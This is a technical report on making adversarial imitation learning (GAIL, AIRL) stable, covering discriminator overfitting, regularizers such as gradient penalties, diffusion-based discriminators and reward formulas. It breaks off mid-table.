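# Making adversarial reward learning stable and sample-efficient in practice

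## How adversarial reward learning works and where it goes wrong

Adversarial imitation learning (AIL) is a family of machine learning methods that train a program to imitate an expert, using recordings of the expert's behaviour instead of a hand-written measure of success. AIL trains two neural networks together. The policy chooses actions, and the discriminator, a classifier, estimates the probability that a sample of behaviour came from the expert rather than the policy. The policy receives this estimate as its reward.

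The design comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images or other data and a second network classifies them as real or generated. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) applied it to sequences of actions, in a method known as GAIL. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced AIRL, a variant meant to learn a reward that still works when the environment changes. Both methods are hard to train because training often fails to converge and the policy needs a very large number of trial steps.

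### Learning from demonstrations

At each step, a policy receives a state, which describes the current situation (for a simulated robot, the angles and speeds of its joints), and returns an action, such as a torque for each motor. The environment, which is a simulator or the physical world, then produces the next state. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the data from it are a rollout. In reinforcement learning, the environment also returns a number at each step, called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total. In imitation learning, the learner gets demonstrations instead of a reward from the environment. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines demonstrations as records of the states an expert visited and the actions it took there. The expert may be a person or another program.

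The simplest use of demonstrations is behavioural cloning (BC), supervised learning of the expert's action in each recorded state. Because BC learns only from these recordings, it needs no environment, but its training data cover only states that the expert reached. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes how a small error takes the policy into a state that the recordings hardly cover, where its next action is less accurate, so it moves further from the expert's path. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) gives the example of driving, where the cloned policy cannot learn how to return to the road if no demonstration includes it.

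Theoretical bounds on how fast these errors compound differ largely because they cover different cases. In the classic bound, a clone with an average error rate of ε per step and up to one point of reward per step can lose on the order of εH² points over an episode of H steps, because one early mistake can spoil everything after it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the loss grows only linearly in H if training maximizes the log-probability of the expert's actions, the expert is deterministic, and a single network capable of representing the expert serves all time steps. In their tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer episodes did not make the clone relatively worse.

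In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed stable control problems with continuous actions, such as torques. In these problems, any smooth deterministic policy learned from recordings alone makes errors in execution that are exponentially larger in H than its errors on the expert's data. This is a worst case, and policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid it. But the result covers every algorithm that learns a smooth deterministic policy from recordings alone, so a better loss function does not help.

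In the benchmark *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (November 2026) cloned a computer player of Klask, a tabletop game in which players move their pegs with magnets under the board. As they raised the number of recorded steps from 80,000 to 5 million, the clone's predictions on unseen expert states improved at every stage, and R² (the share of variance explained) rose from 0.44 to 0.67. But its goal difference stayed about 0.015 per episode below the expert's. This pattern fits compounding errors, though the experiment did not isolate the opponent's contribution.

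One remedy, DAgger, has the expert label the states that the learner reaches, so the expert must stay available. Beyond the initial demonstrations, AIL needs only access to the environment.

### One iteration of GAIL

GAIL tries to match the expert's occupancy measure, the distribution of state-action pairs that a policy visits. Ho and Ermon write it as

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, P(sₜ = s) is the probability that the policy is in state s at step t, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight. Each policy has exactly one occupancy measure, and each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. Matching the expert's therefore means recovering the expert's policy. Drift now has a cost, because a policy that wanders off visits pairs the expert does not visit, and a classifier can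 separate them.

An iteration runs as follows.

1. The current policy acts in the environment for a batch of episodes, and the program stores the resulting state-action pairs.
2. The discriminator takes one or more gradient steps on a mixture of expert pairs and policy pairs. Its loss is the cross-entropy, −mean[ln D] over the expert pairs plus −mean[ln(1 − D)] over the policy pairs, where D is its estimated probability that a pair came from the expert.
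3. A formula converts D into a reward for each pair in the new rollouts. GAIL's formula is −ln(1 − D); others exist, with different side effects.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy as if the environment had issued those rewards, and the cycle starts again.

Santana illustrates the cycle with invented scores. The discriminator gives an expert trajectory 0.9 and the learner's trajectory 0.3. After the policy update, the learner's new trajectory scores 0.7. Under GAIL's formula, this raises the reward from 0.36 to 1.20. The discriminator then trains on the new trajectory, and the score drops again.

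Later code may label the discriminator's output the opposite way from the original paper. Ho and Ermon define D as the probability that a pair came from the policy, and have the policy minimize ln D. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) uses the probability that it came from the expert, as this report does. Mixing the two conventions trains the policy away from the expert.

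GAIL's appeal comes from its original results. On the harder simulated robots, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance at every dataset size. On a 3D humanoid, it matched the expert, while cloning never passed 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, Reacher.

Fu and colleagues point out that GAIL's discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere after a perfect run, so it is no use as a reward for training anything else. AIRL builds the policy's action probability into the discriminator, D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), and splits the learned function f into a reward term and a shaping term that absorbs the influence of the environment's dynamics. It rewards the policy with the logit, ln D − ln(1 − D), and keeps the reward term for later use.

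AIRL builds on *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016), which proved that one method of inferring an expert's reward is mathematically equivalent to a GAN whose discriminator also receives the generator's density. AIRL is guaranteed to recover the true reward, up to an added constant, only under narrow conditions. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), these include that the true reward depends on the state alone, the dynamics are deterministic, and training reaches the exact solution. In Fu and colleagues' own tests, AIRL imitated experts about as well as GAIL did.

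### What an ideal discriminator computes

Hold the policy fixed and let the discriminator take any value at any state-action pair. Write p for the expert's density at one pair and q for the policy's, both normalized to sum to one over all pairs. With equal amounts of expert and policy data, the pair contributes

p ln D + q ln(1 − D)

to the quantity that the discriminator maximizes, which is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed. The derivative with respect to D is p/D − q/(1 − D). Setting it to zero gives p(1 − D) = qD, and so

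D* = p / (p + q).

The second derivative is negative, so this is a maximum. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) proved the result for GANs in general. It follows that D*/(1 − D*) = p/q, so the logit of the ideal discriminator is ln(p/q), the log density ratio.

Suppose the expert's density at some pair is 0.02 and the policy's is 0.005. Then D* = 0.02/0.025 = 0.8, and the logit is ln 4, about 1.39. If the policy visited the pair four times as often as the expert, the logit would be −1.39. If the densities were equal, it would be zero. These values assume equal numbers of expert and policy samples. With three policy samples for every expert sample, every logit falls by ln 3, about 1.10.

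Substituting D* back into the objective shows that the game minimizes, up to a constant, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures. This divergence is a distance-like quantity that is zero only when the two measures coincide.

Real training only approximates this. The expert's density is unknown, so training uses a handful of recordings in its place. The ideal classifier for a finite set of recordings outputs 1 on each recorded pair and 0 elsewhere, so it scores a near miss no higher than any other unrecorded pair. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that optimizing the discriminator to completion on finite data would cause overfitting, so they alternated short updates of the two networks instead.

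### The algorithms that update the policy

On-policy algorithms learn only from data that the current policy has just produced, and then throw the data away. Off-policy algorithms also learn from data that earlier policies produced. They keep past experience in a replay buffer and draw training batches from it, so each environment step does more work. Most of them rely on a critic, a further network that estimates the total future reward after a given action in a given state. Four algorithms recur in this field:

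- TRPO (trust region policy optimization) is on-policy and limits how far each update may move the policy's action probabilities.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization) achieves similar restraint with a simpler clipped objective and reuses each fresh batch a few times, which makes it nearly on-policy.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) is off-policy and adds a bonus for entropy, the randomness of the policy's actions.
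- TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) is off-policy, trains a deterministic policy, and uses the lower of two critics' estimates to avoid overestimation.

### A reward that moves

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward function. A state-action pair that earns one point now still earns one point a million steps later, so a critic's estimates can converge to the true values. In AIL, the discriminator changes the reward function while the policy is learning to maximize it, a problem Blondé and colleagues discuss as non-stationarity.

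In the earlier example, if the expert's density stays at 0.02 while the policy's rises from 0.005 to 0.02 as it learns to imitate the expert, D* falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and GAIL's reward for the pair falls from 1.61 to 0.69. The action is as good as before, but its reward drops because the policy now takes it as often as the expert does.

Because the discriminator keeps changing the reward, a critic trained on earlier rewards is always somewhat out of date. Its errors affect the policy, whose new behaviour changes the discriminator again. The learned reward is also a poor measure of progress, since it can fall while the policy improves. However, Blondé and colleagues point out that the designer can inspect this reward and control how it changes, unlike a faulty reward from an unknown environment.

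### How training fails

With few demonstrations, the discriminator can memorize them. Ho and Ermon's trajectories held about 50 state-action pairs each, so four of them give a discriminator with more than 10,000 weights only about 200 expert examples. A discriminator that has memorized the demonstrations outputs D close to 1 on them and close to 0 on everything the policy does, and it gives low scores to expert data held out of training. The policy then gets almost no extra reward for improving, since GAIL's reward is about 0.001 at D = 0.001 and still only 0.01 at D = 0.01. The usual countermeasure is to add a penalty that limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change.

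When a researcher has access to the true return, oscillation is visible as performance that rises, falls back and rises again. Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*, traced part of the problem to GAIL's objective. They modelled training as a system of differential equations and proved that the intended end point, an expert policy with D = 0.5 everywhere, is not a resting point if the objective contains an entropy bonus. At that point the discriminator scores all actions equally, so only the bonus still acts on the policy, pushing it toward randomness. The proof's scope is limited, because the resting point does exist without the bonus, and Ho and Ermon set the bonus to zero on every task except Reacher.

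Alternating updates can also fail in ways that AIL shares with GANs. The updates may circle without converging, or the policy may collapse onto one of several expert behaviours. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), a paper on training language models, lists mode cycling, where the policy rotates through behaviours, and discriminator forgetting. Its training recipe mixes older samples into the discriminator's data to reduce both.

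The demand for environment steps is easier to diagnose. The policy improves, but too slowly to finish learning within the allotted steps. Ho and Ermon acknowledged that GAIL needs few demonstrations but many environment steps, about as many as TRPO had needed to train the expert from the true reward. In Orsini and colleagues' experiments, PPO needed far more steps than the off-policy algorithms, so the choice of algorithm accounts for part of the demand.

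Another problem is sensitivity to settings, where a configuration that works on one task fails on the next. Orsini and colleagues found that rescaling the inputs to a standard range could greatly help or hurt performance, depending on the environment. Settings also interact. The best learning rate for the discriminator depends on its regularization, so tuning one with the other fixed can give misleading results.

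The last failure occurs when the discriminator relies on shortcuts, which are features that separate expert data from policy data but are irrelevant to the task. Typically, the policy performs badly although the training statistics look healthy. This may have happened in Sohm and colleagues' GAIL run on Klask. The discriminator's loss held steady near 0.68, close to the 0.69 of a coin flip, and its accuracy was 55–60%, roughly what a well-matched policy would produce. However, the policy drifted passively toward the centre of the board.

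Sohm and colleagues tested what the discriminator had learned by varying the distance between peg and ball while holding the rest of the state fixed. The logit fell steadily as the distance grew, so the discriminator had picked up a relevant feature, that the expert stays near the ball. But the logit moved only between 0.00 and 0.09, which in GAIL's formula is a reward between 0.69 and 0.74. The expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second, while the GAIL policy's were at its own limit of 1.0 on 99.65% of steps. Sohm and colleagues warn that the discriminator may have distinguished the expert from the policy by action size alone.

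The low accuracy counts against that explanation, because speed alone would have allowed almost perfect classification. However, their code froze the discriminator whenever its accuracy on policy samples passed 75%, which may have kept the shortcut from showing up in the statistics. Giving the expert and the policy the same speed limit would have shown whether the explanation was right.

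## Regularizing the discriminator

Regularization is any change to training that keeps a classifier from fitting its data too closely. Ordinary classifiers need it to do well on new data. An AIL discriminator needs it for that reason and also because, if it separates the expert from the policy perfectly, its output contains almost no information about how the policy could improve.

### Why perfect separation gives a poor reward

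Suppose that behaviour is a single number x. The expert always produces x = 1.0, the policy currently produces x = 0.9, and the discriminator's logit is wx + b. The best boundary lies halfway between them, at 0.95, which makes the logit +0.05w for the expert and −0.05w for the policy. The cross-entropy loss is then

2 ln(1 + e^(−0.05w)).

This expression falls as w rises but never reaches zero, so training increases w without bound. The table shows GAIL's reward, −ln(1 − D), for a policy that happens to try x = 0.92, a small step in the right direction.

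| w | D at the expert (1.0) | D at the policy (0.9) | Reward gained by moving from 0.90 to 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.080 |
| 100 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | about 10⁻¹³ |

A moderately steep discriminator gives the clearest signal. At w = 1,000, the gain is far smaller than the noise in any policy update. A GAN's generator receives the discriminator's gradient, which points toward better outputs, but an AIL policy usually gets only a score for each sample and must learn from the differences between them. Using the logit as the reward keeps the gain from vanishing, but the gain becomes 0.02w, so the reward's scale keeps growing as the discriminator trains.

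More data would not help in this example, because the two behaviours do not overlap. An ideal discriminator separates them perfectly whether the policy is at 0.9 or at 0.1, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is at its maximum, ln 2, in both cases.

If the slope of the logit is limited to 1, the logits for the expert and the policy can differ by at most 0.1, and D stays between about 0.49 and 0.51. If the policy were at 0.5, they could differ by 0.5. The gap between the scores now depends on how far the policy is from the expert, information that is lost when training has no such limit. The Wasserstein GAN (2017) uses the same idea. Its discriminator is trained to find the largest difference in average score that a function with slope at most 1 can produce between two distributions. This difference equals the average distance that one distribution would have to move to become the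 other.

A limit on a function's slope is called Lipschitz continuity. A function f is k-Lipschitz if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ k‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs, and locally k-Lipschitz if this holds only near particular points. The effect of a given k depends on whether it limits D or the logit. The slope of D is D(1 − D) times the slope of the logit, so it is at most a quarter as large. In the example, a limit of 1 on D itself would allow values from 0.45 to 0.55. The effect also depends on the units of x. If x were in centimetres instead of metres, the same limit would permit a gap 100 times as large.

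### Limiting the slope directly

A gradient penalty adds a term to the discriminator's loss:

λ · mean[(‖∇D(x̂)‖ − k)²]

Here ∇D(x̂) is the gradient of the discriminator's output with respect to its input, k is the gradient's target length, and λ is the penalty weight. The usual version, from later work on the Wasserstein GAN, is as follows.

1. Draw a batch of expert pairs and an equally large batch of policy pairs, and match them at random.
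2. For each match, draw u uniformly between 0 and 1 and form the interpolated input x̂ = u·x_policy + (1 − u)·x_expert, where x contains both state and action.
3. Compute the gradient of D at x̂ by automatic differentiation, and take its length.
4. Add the penalty to the cross-entropy and update the weights. This step differentiates through a gradient, which is the main extra cost.

Blondé and colleagues use k = 1 and λ = 10, the values from the GAN literature. The formula penalizes slopes both above and below k. A one-sided version, which penalizes only slopes above k, performed about the same in their tests, so an upper limit on the slope appears to be enough.

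Spectral normalization limits the slope by dividing each weight matrix W by its largest singular value σ(W), the most that W can stretch any input vector. Computing σ exactly at every update would be slow, so implementations keep a running vector u for each layer and apply one step of power iteration: v = Wᵀu, then u = Wv, each rescaled to length 1, which gives σ ≈ uᵀWv. If the activation functions have slope at most 1, as ReLU and tanh do, the logit's slope is then at most 1 for every input. The method has no penalty weight to tune. However, the actual slope may be far below 1, because the output a layer stretches most rarely points in the direction that the next layer stretches most, and this can leave the discriminator too flat.

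### Regularizers from ordinary classification

Weight decay adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. In the one-dimensional example, with λ = 0.001 applied to w, the loss has a minimum at w ≈ 16, where D is 0.69 for the expert and 0.31 for the policy. These values are close to the most informative row of the table, but the right λ depends on the data and the size of the network.

Dropout sets each hidden unit to zero with probability r during training and rescales the rest by 1/(1 − r), so the average activation stays the same. This prevents the discriminator from relying on a few units that respond to particular demonstrations.

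Mixup trains the discriminator on blends of expert and policy samples, x̃ = u·x_expert + (1 − u)·x_policy, where u is drawn from a Beta distribution and also serves as the blend's label. The loss is −u ln D(x̃) − (1 − u) ln(1 − D(x̃)). The inputs resemble those of the gradient penalty, but Mixup specifies the value of D at these points rather than the slope. In the example, the ideal D rises linearly from 0 at x = 0.9 to 1 at x = 1.0, so a policy that moves partway toward the expert gets partial credit. However, the line becomes steeper as the policy approaches the expert, because D still has to rise from 0 to 1 over a shorter distance.

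An entropy bonus, which is separate from the one for the policy's actions, encourages less confident discriminator outputs by subtracting λ·H(D) from the loss, where H(D) = −D ln D − (1 − D) ln(1 − D). If m is the size of the logit on a perfectly separated sample, setting the derivative to zero gives λ·m·σ(m) = 1, where σ is the logistic function, which converts a logit into a probability. For small λ, the logit stops growing near 1/λ. With λ = 0.5, the discriminator settles at D ≈ 0.90 on expert data, but with λ = 0.001 its logit could in principle reach 1,000, so a small bonus does almost nothing to prevent memorization.

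Label smoothing replaces the expert's label of 1 with a less certain one, which Blondé and colleagues draw uniformly between 0.7 and 1.2. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so only the average label matters, and the discriminator's ideal output on a memorized expert pair is 0.95 instead of 1. The policy's label remains 0, so nothing stops the discriminator's scores on policy pairs from collapsing toward 0.

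### Relaxing the labels and restricting the input

The positive-unlabelled loss, which Xu and Denil brought to AIL, starts from an objection to the labels themselves. As the policy improves, some of its behaviour is as good as the expert's, yet the standard loss still trains the discriminator to reject it. The discriminator can then lower its loss only by finding irrelevant differences. The alternative treats policy data as unlabelled, a mixture with an assumed share η of expert-like behaviour. The loss becomes

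η·mean_E[−ln D] + max(0, mean_π[−ln(1 − D)] − η·mean_E[−ln(1 − D)])

where E stands for expert data and π for policy data. The subtraction removes the expected contribution of the expert-like share, and the maximum stops the estimate from going negative, which no true loss of this kind can do. The main setting is η.

If the mixture assumption holds, the ideal output is D = ηp/q, where p is the expert's density and q is the policy's. A policy that matches the expert exactly then scores η instead of 0.5. Early in training, though, the assumption is usually false, because hardly any of the policy's behaviour is expert-like. With η = 0.5 and a discriminator that gives the expert 0.99, the second term is zero as long as D on the policy's data is no higher than 0.9, so the loss does not penalize a high score for poor imitation.

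Blondé and colleagues found that the positive-unlabelled loss kept the policy from reaching expert-like behaviour in every environment they tried. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the return levelled off at about 1,000, against roughly 4,100 for the expert. Hopper gives one point per step for staying upright, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a robot that stood still would get about the same return. Overly high discriminator scores would explain the plateau, but they did not test this. The loss was also designed for images, where irrelevant differences are more common than in joint angles.

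The variational discriminator bottleneck, from Peng and colleagues in 2018, restricts how much information about the input reaches the classifier. An encoder turns each input x into a random code z, drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on x, and the classifier receives only z. Training minimizes the cross-entropy subject to

mean[KL(E(z | x) ‖ N(0, I))] ≤ I_c

where E(z | x) is the encoder's distribution, N(0, I) is a standard normal distribution and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The left side is an upper bound on the mutual information between x and z, which is the amount that the code reveals about the input. A multiplier β enforces the limit. After each update, β becomes max(0, β + α(KL − I_c)), where KL is the current average and α is a step size, so the pressure rises only while the code carries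 too much information.

Suppose the encoder maps the expert's x to a normal distribution centred on +m and the policy's to one centred on −m, both with variance 1. The divergence is m²/2, so a limit of I_c = 0.5 allows m = 1, and the best possible classifier is right 84% of the time, however long it trains. With I_c = 0.1, it is right 67% of the time. The overlap comes from the noise in the code, so it remains even if the original behaviours do not overlap. Blondé and colleagues left the bottleneck out of their comparison, partly because they preferred simpler methods and partly because later work showed that it amounts to smoothing the labels.

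### The case for smooth rewards in off-policy learning

Blondé and colleagues claim that off-policy AIL does not work unless something limits the slope of the learned reward, which is the strongest claim made for any single regularizer. They argue that overfitting spreads from the discriminator to the critic and then to the policy. A discriminator that memorizes expert pairs creates narrow peaks in the reward. The critic learns by bootstrapping, meaning that it trains toward the current reward plus its own estimate for the next state, so a peak in the reward becomes a peak in the estimated value. A deterministic policy then shifts its actions toward that peak. On-policy GAIL suffers less because it estimates values by summing rewards over long stretches of an episode, so a single peak changes the estimate little.

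They support the argument with a theorem about how smooth the value function is when the reward is smooth. It assumes that the dynamics and the policy are both deterministic and differentiable. Let δ be an upper bound on the reward's slope, A on how strongly the next state responds to the current state and action, and B on how strongly the action responds to the state. The paper states that if γ²C < 1, where C = A²·max(1, B²), the slope of the true value function is at most δ/√(1 − γ²C).

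That bound is too tight. Suppose the state never changes, the action has no effect, and the reward is δ times the state. Then A = 1, B = 0 and the value is δ/(1 − γ) times the state. At γ = 0.99 the value's slope is 100δ, but the bound is only about 7δ. The proof wrongly bounds the squared length of a sum by the sum of the squared lengths, which can fail when the terms point the same way. The triangle inequality gives a correct, looser bound of δ/(1 − γA√(1 + B²)), as long as the denominator is positive.

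The qualitative conclusion still holds after the correction. A smooth reward gives a smooth value function unless the dynamics and the policy amplify small differences, in which case the slopes can compound over the episode. But the theorem only sets an upper limit and does not prove that learning fails when the reward is steep, so the claim that a smooth reward is necessary depends on the experiments.

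Those experiments used six simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics engine, ranging from a double pendulum to a humanoid with 376 state variables. The learner had up to ten demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. Every configuration ran with five base random seeds for a fixed 12 or 48 hours. An off-policy algorithm trained the policy, critic and discriminator from a replay buffer.

Without a gradient penalty, the policy collected almost no reward. Spectral normalization helped slightly, and adding label smoothing to it helped considerably, but the policy still collected far less reward than the expert. With the penalty, the policy came close to the expert, and label smoothing added little. The penalty made a large difference on every task except the double pendulum, which was the easiest.

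On-policy GAIL, by contrast, reached its best performance without the penalty, and got there sooner without it on Ant and HalfCheetah. The penalty still sped up learning on Hopper and Walker2d and gave the best result on the humanoid. That the penalty was optional here but necessary in the off-policy setting is good evidence for the bootstrapping part of the argument.

Another ablation shows that smoothing the critic is not enough. All the off-policy runs used target policy smoothing, which adds noise to the action in the critic's training target. Blondé and colleagues show that this acts approximately like a gradient penalty on the critic with respect to the action. The runs without the discriminator's gradient penalty still failed. Two methods that normalize returns by running statistics also brought no improvement, and they made results worse on Hopper and Walker2d. This is probably because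 the statistics include rewards from outdated discriminators.

They also varied where the penalty applies. One alternative, DRAGAN, penalizes the discriminator's slope at expert samples with added noise, and another does the same around policy samples. Penalizing it at points interpolated between expert and policy samples worked better on the four harder tasks and made training steadier. The noise had a variance of 10, although the simulator clips observations to between −5 and 5, so the noisy points were spread over much of the input space throughout training. Interpolated points concentrate in the shrinking gap between policy and expert, which the policy still has to cross. The result is therefore evidence against very wide noise, but weaker evidence against penalties near expert data in general.

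The target and weight interact. A target of k = 0, which favours a completely flat discriminator, worked only with a very small λ. With k = 1, weights below 10 gave lower returns. To see whether the limit actually held, Blondé and colleagues computed

exp(−max(0, ‖∇D‖ − k)²)

at the state-action pairs that the policy visited. The result is 1 where the slope is within the limit and approaches 0 where it is far above. It stayed near 1 with interpolated inputs and λ = 10, near 0 without a penalty, and between 0.1 and 0.7 with the noise-based versions. Across these settings, higher values went with higher returns.

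Blondé and colleagues conclude that, in their computational setting, the gradient penalty is both necessary and sufficient for near-expert performance off-policy. But a much larger study by Orsini and colleagues found that dropout and weight decay often match it, and that easier tasks need no explicit regularizer. Blondé and colleagues reply that these methods also limit the discriminator's slopes, though indirectly. Weight decay keeps the weights small, and dropout multiplies each layer's Lipschitz constant by 1 − r, where r is the dropout rate.

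The reply makes the idea of smoothness more plausible but weakens the case for the gradient penalty in particular. It also does not explain why spectral normalization failed in their own experiments, even though that method limits the slope more strictly than a gradient penalty does. The limit may have left the discriminator too flat, or the learning rate may have suited only the penalty. The evidence supports controlling the discriminator's slope in off-policy AIL, but it does not show that only one method can do so.

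### Diffusion models as discriminators

Another response to overfitting is to replace the network. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning*, built the discriminator from a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise that someone has added to a data point, and it predicts well on data that resemble its training set. Their method, DRAIL, gives the model a noisy state-action pair together with a label, c⁺ for expert or c⁻ for policy, and measures the squared prediction error L under each label. The discriminator is

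D(s, a) = σ(L(s, a, c⁻) − L(s, a, c⁺)).

The logit is the diffusion model's error in predicting the noise under the other label minus its error under the expert label, so D exceeds 0.5 when the model predicts better under the expert label. Generating data with this model would take 1,000 steps, but DRAIL samples one noise level at random and needs only two predictions per pair. It trains the model with the usual cross-entropy loss and uses the logit as the reward for the policy, which is trained with PPO.

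An earlier method, DiffAIL, uses a diffusion model without labels and sets D = e^(−L), where L is the model's error. This fixes the boundary at an error of ln 2, about 0.69, wherever the real boundary between expert and policy lies. DRAIL avoids this fixed threshold by comparing two errors.

Lai and colleagues tested the methods on six tasks with five seeds each. The table gives success rates for the first four tasks and average returns for the last two. WAIL is a variant of GAIL based on the Wasserstein distance.

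| Task | BC | GAIL | WAIL | DiffAIL | DRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation | 61.6% | 68.6% | 63.9% | 94.1% | 96.8% |
| Pushing a block with a robot arm | 82.0% | 33.7% | 91.6% | 93.7% | 95.8% |
| Rotating a block in a robot hand | 91.3% | 43.8% | 29.4% | 97.5% | 93.9% |
| Four-legged robot reaching a goal | 33.0% | 22.0% | 33.8% | 29.6% | 39.0% |
| Two-legged walking | 5,431 | 3,581 | 2,521 | 4,639 | 5,381 |
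| Car racing from images | 535 | 298 | −72 | 690 | 746 |

DRAIL beat GAIL on every task, but DiffAIL was better at rotating the block and behavioural cloning was marginally better at walking. DRAIL's advantage was clearest with little data. With a single walking demonstration of 1,000 steps, it averaged 4,960 points, against 3,055 for cloning and 961 for GAIL. On the block-pushing task, when starting positions and goals varied twice as much as in the demonstrations, DRAIL succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 17% for GAIL.

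A toy experiment connects these results to the smoothness of the discriminator's output. The expert's action was a sine function of a one-dimensional state, with a little noise. GAIL's discriminator gave high values in a narrow band around the demonstrations and hardly distinguished between points outside it. DRAIL's output fell gradually with distance from the demonstrations, so a poor action could score better than a worse one.

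The comparison does not establish that the diffusion model caused DRAIL's better results. Lai and colleagues ran GAIL with a gradient penalty as a baseline but left it out of their table of final scores, although practitioners need that comparison most. On three of the tasks, GAIL's discriminator had hidden layers of 64 units and DRAIL's had 1,024. For car racing, the listed settings are 2 million environment steps for GAIL and WAIL and 20 million for the two diffusion methods. DRAIL also maintained its performance in the maze when its learning rates varied from a fifth to five times their normal values, but this test covered one task and did not make the same changes to GAIL. The results do not yet justify DRAIL as a first choice, but it is worth trying when demonstrations are scarce and an ordinary network with regularization has failed.

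### Guiding the discriminator with density estimates

Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, regularize a discriminator that weights training examples instead of providing an adversarial reward. Their framework, RAIL, uses a small set of expert demonstrations and a much larger supplementary set from random or mediocre policies. The discriminator learns to separate the two sets, and the policy then learns by behavioural cloning, with each example weighted by D/(1 − D). The discriminator overfits much as it does in adversarial reward learning, and a large imbalance between the sets biases it against expert-like behaviour.

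The regularizer pulls D toward a separate estimate of what it should be:

λ · mean[(D(s, a) − p_E/(p_E + p_S))²]

Here p_E and p_S are estimated densities of the state-action pair in the expert and supplementary data. Each is the probability of the action given the state times the density of the state. The first factor comes from a policy cloned from that dataset alone, and the second from a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a sum of bell-shaped clusters. These estimates are rough, so they should matter most early in training, when the discriminator is even less accurate. The weight λ is therefore 1 for the first 10,000 steps and then falls as 1/(1 + log(t − 9,999)), where t is the step number. With a natural logarithm, it is about 0.08 by step 100,000.

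The cleanest test adds the regularizer to an existing weighted-cloning method, with 10,000 expert demonstrations and no noise. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert, scores rose by three to six points on each of four tasks: from 82.5 to 88.0 on Hopper, 81.8 to 84.9 on HalfCheetah, 73.9 to 78.4 on Walker2d and 66.8 to 71.4 on Ant.

The framework's larger gains in robustness come mainly from supplementary data that covers a broad range of states, including states that a random policy visits. With strong noise added to the states, RAIL scored 62 on Hopper, while plain cloning scored 10. But when Yoon and Seo restricted the supplementary data to the medium-expert set, the best of the four types, RAIL's score fell to 13.

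RAIL can also continue learning after deployment. Its returns then fluctuated less than GAIL's on three robots and more on Ant. This comparison gives little evidence about the regularizer, since RAIL updates its policy by weighted cloning and GAIL by TRPO. Standard AIL has a further obstacle because the policy's density changes with every update, so a program would have to keep refitting p_S.

### Recognizing overfitting and choosing a first remedy

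Logging D separately on the training demonstrations and on at least one held-out demonstration is a better check for overfitting than discriminator accuracy alone. Accuracy can be high without overfitting, because an untrained policy behaves nothing like the expert and a good classifier should separate them easily. A much higher D on the training demonstrations than on the held-out data is a sign of memorization. If D is high on both and low on the policy's samples, the discriminator has found a real difference, though it may be a shortcut.

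It also helps to log the spread of rewards within each batch of policy data. A spread close to zero while the policy is still poor matches the bottom row of the first table. When the logit is the reward, the warning sign is instead reward values that keep growing in magnitude.

The length of the input gradient is also informative, but only if it is measured in the right place. At w = 1,000 in the one-dimensional example, D has a slope of 250 at the midpoint between policy and expert and almost zero at the policy's position. This discriminator would get a perfect score on the smoothness measure of Blondé and colleagues, which is computed only where the policy goes. Computing the measure at interpolated points as well reveals the steep slope.

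For off-policy training, the best-supported starting point is a gradient penalty with interpolated inputs, k = 1 and λ = 10. If the held-out gap persists or the rewards remain flat, the discriminator's learning rate is the next setting to change, because its best value depends on the regularizer. Spectral normalization and dropout need less compute, but a fair test of either also requires retuning the learning rate. For on-policy training on a simple task, a reasonable approach is to start without a regularizer and add one if memorization appears in the logs.

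The scale of the inputs determines what a slope of 1 means, so it should be set before the discriminator is regularized. Blondé and colleagues found that normalizing the discriminator's inputs with running statistics mostly hurt performance. A fixed scale, computed once from the demonstrations, at least keeps the slope limit's meaning constant during training.

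## Converting the discriminator's output into a reward

Several formulas can convert the discriminator's logit ℓ, its estimate of the log density ratio, into a reward. Switching formulas changes a single line of code, but it affects which mistakes the policy corrects first and whether it learns to prolong or shorten episodes.

### Four formulas and their divergences

GAIL uses −ln(1 − D), AIRL uses the logit ℓ, and many implementations use ln D. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) added FAIRL, whose reward is −ℓ·e^ℓ. The last three columns give the reward when the expert visits a pair four times as often as the policy, equally often, and a quarter as often.

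| Reward | As a function of ℓ | Divergence | Ratio 4 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
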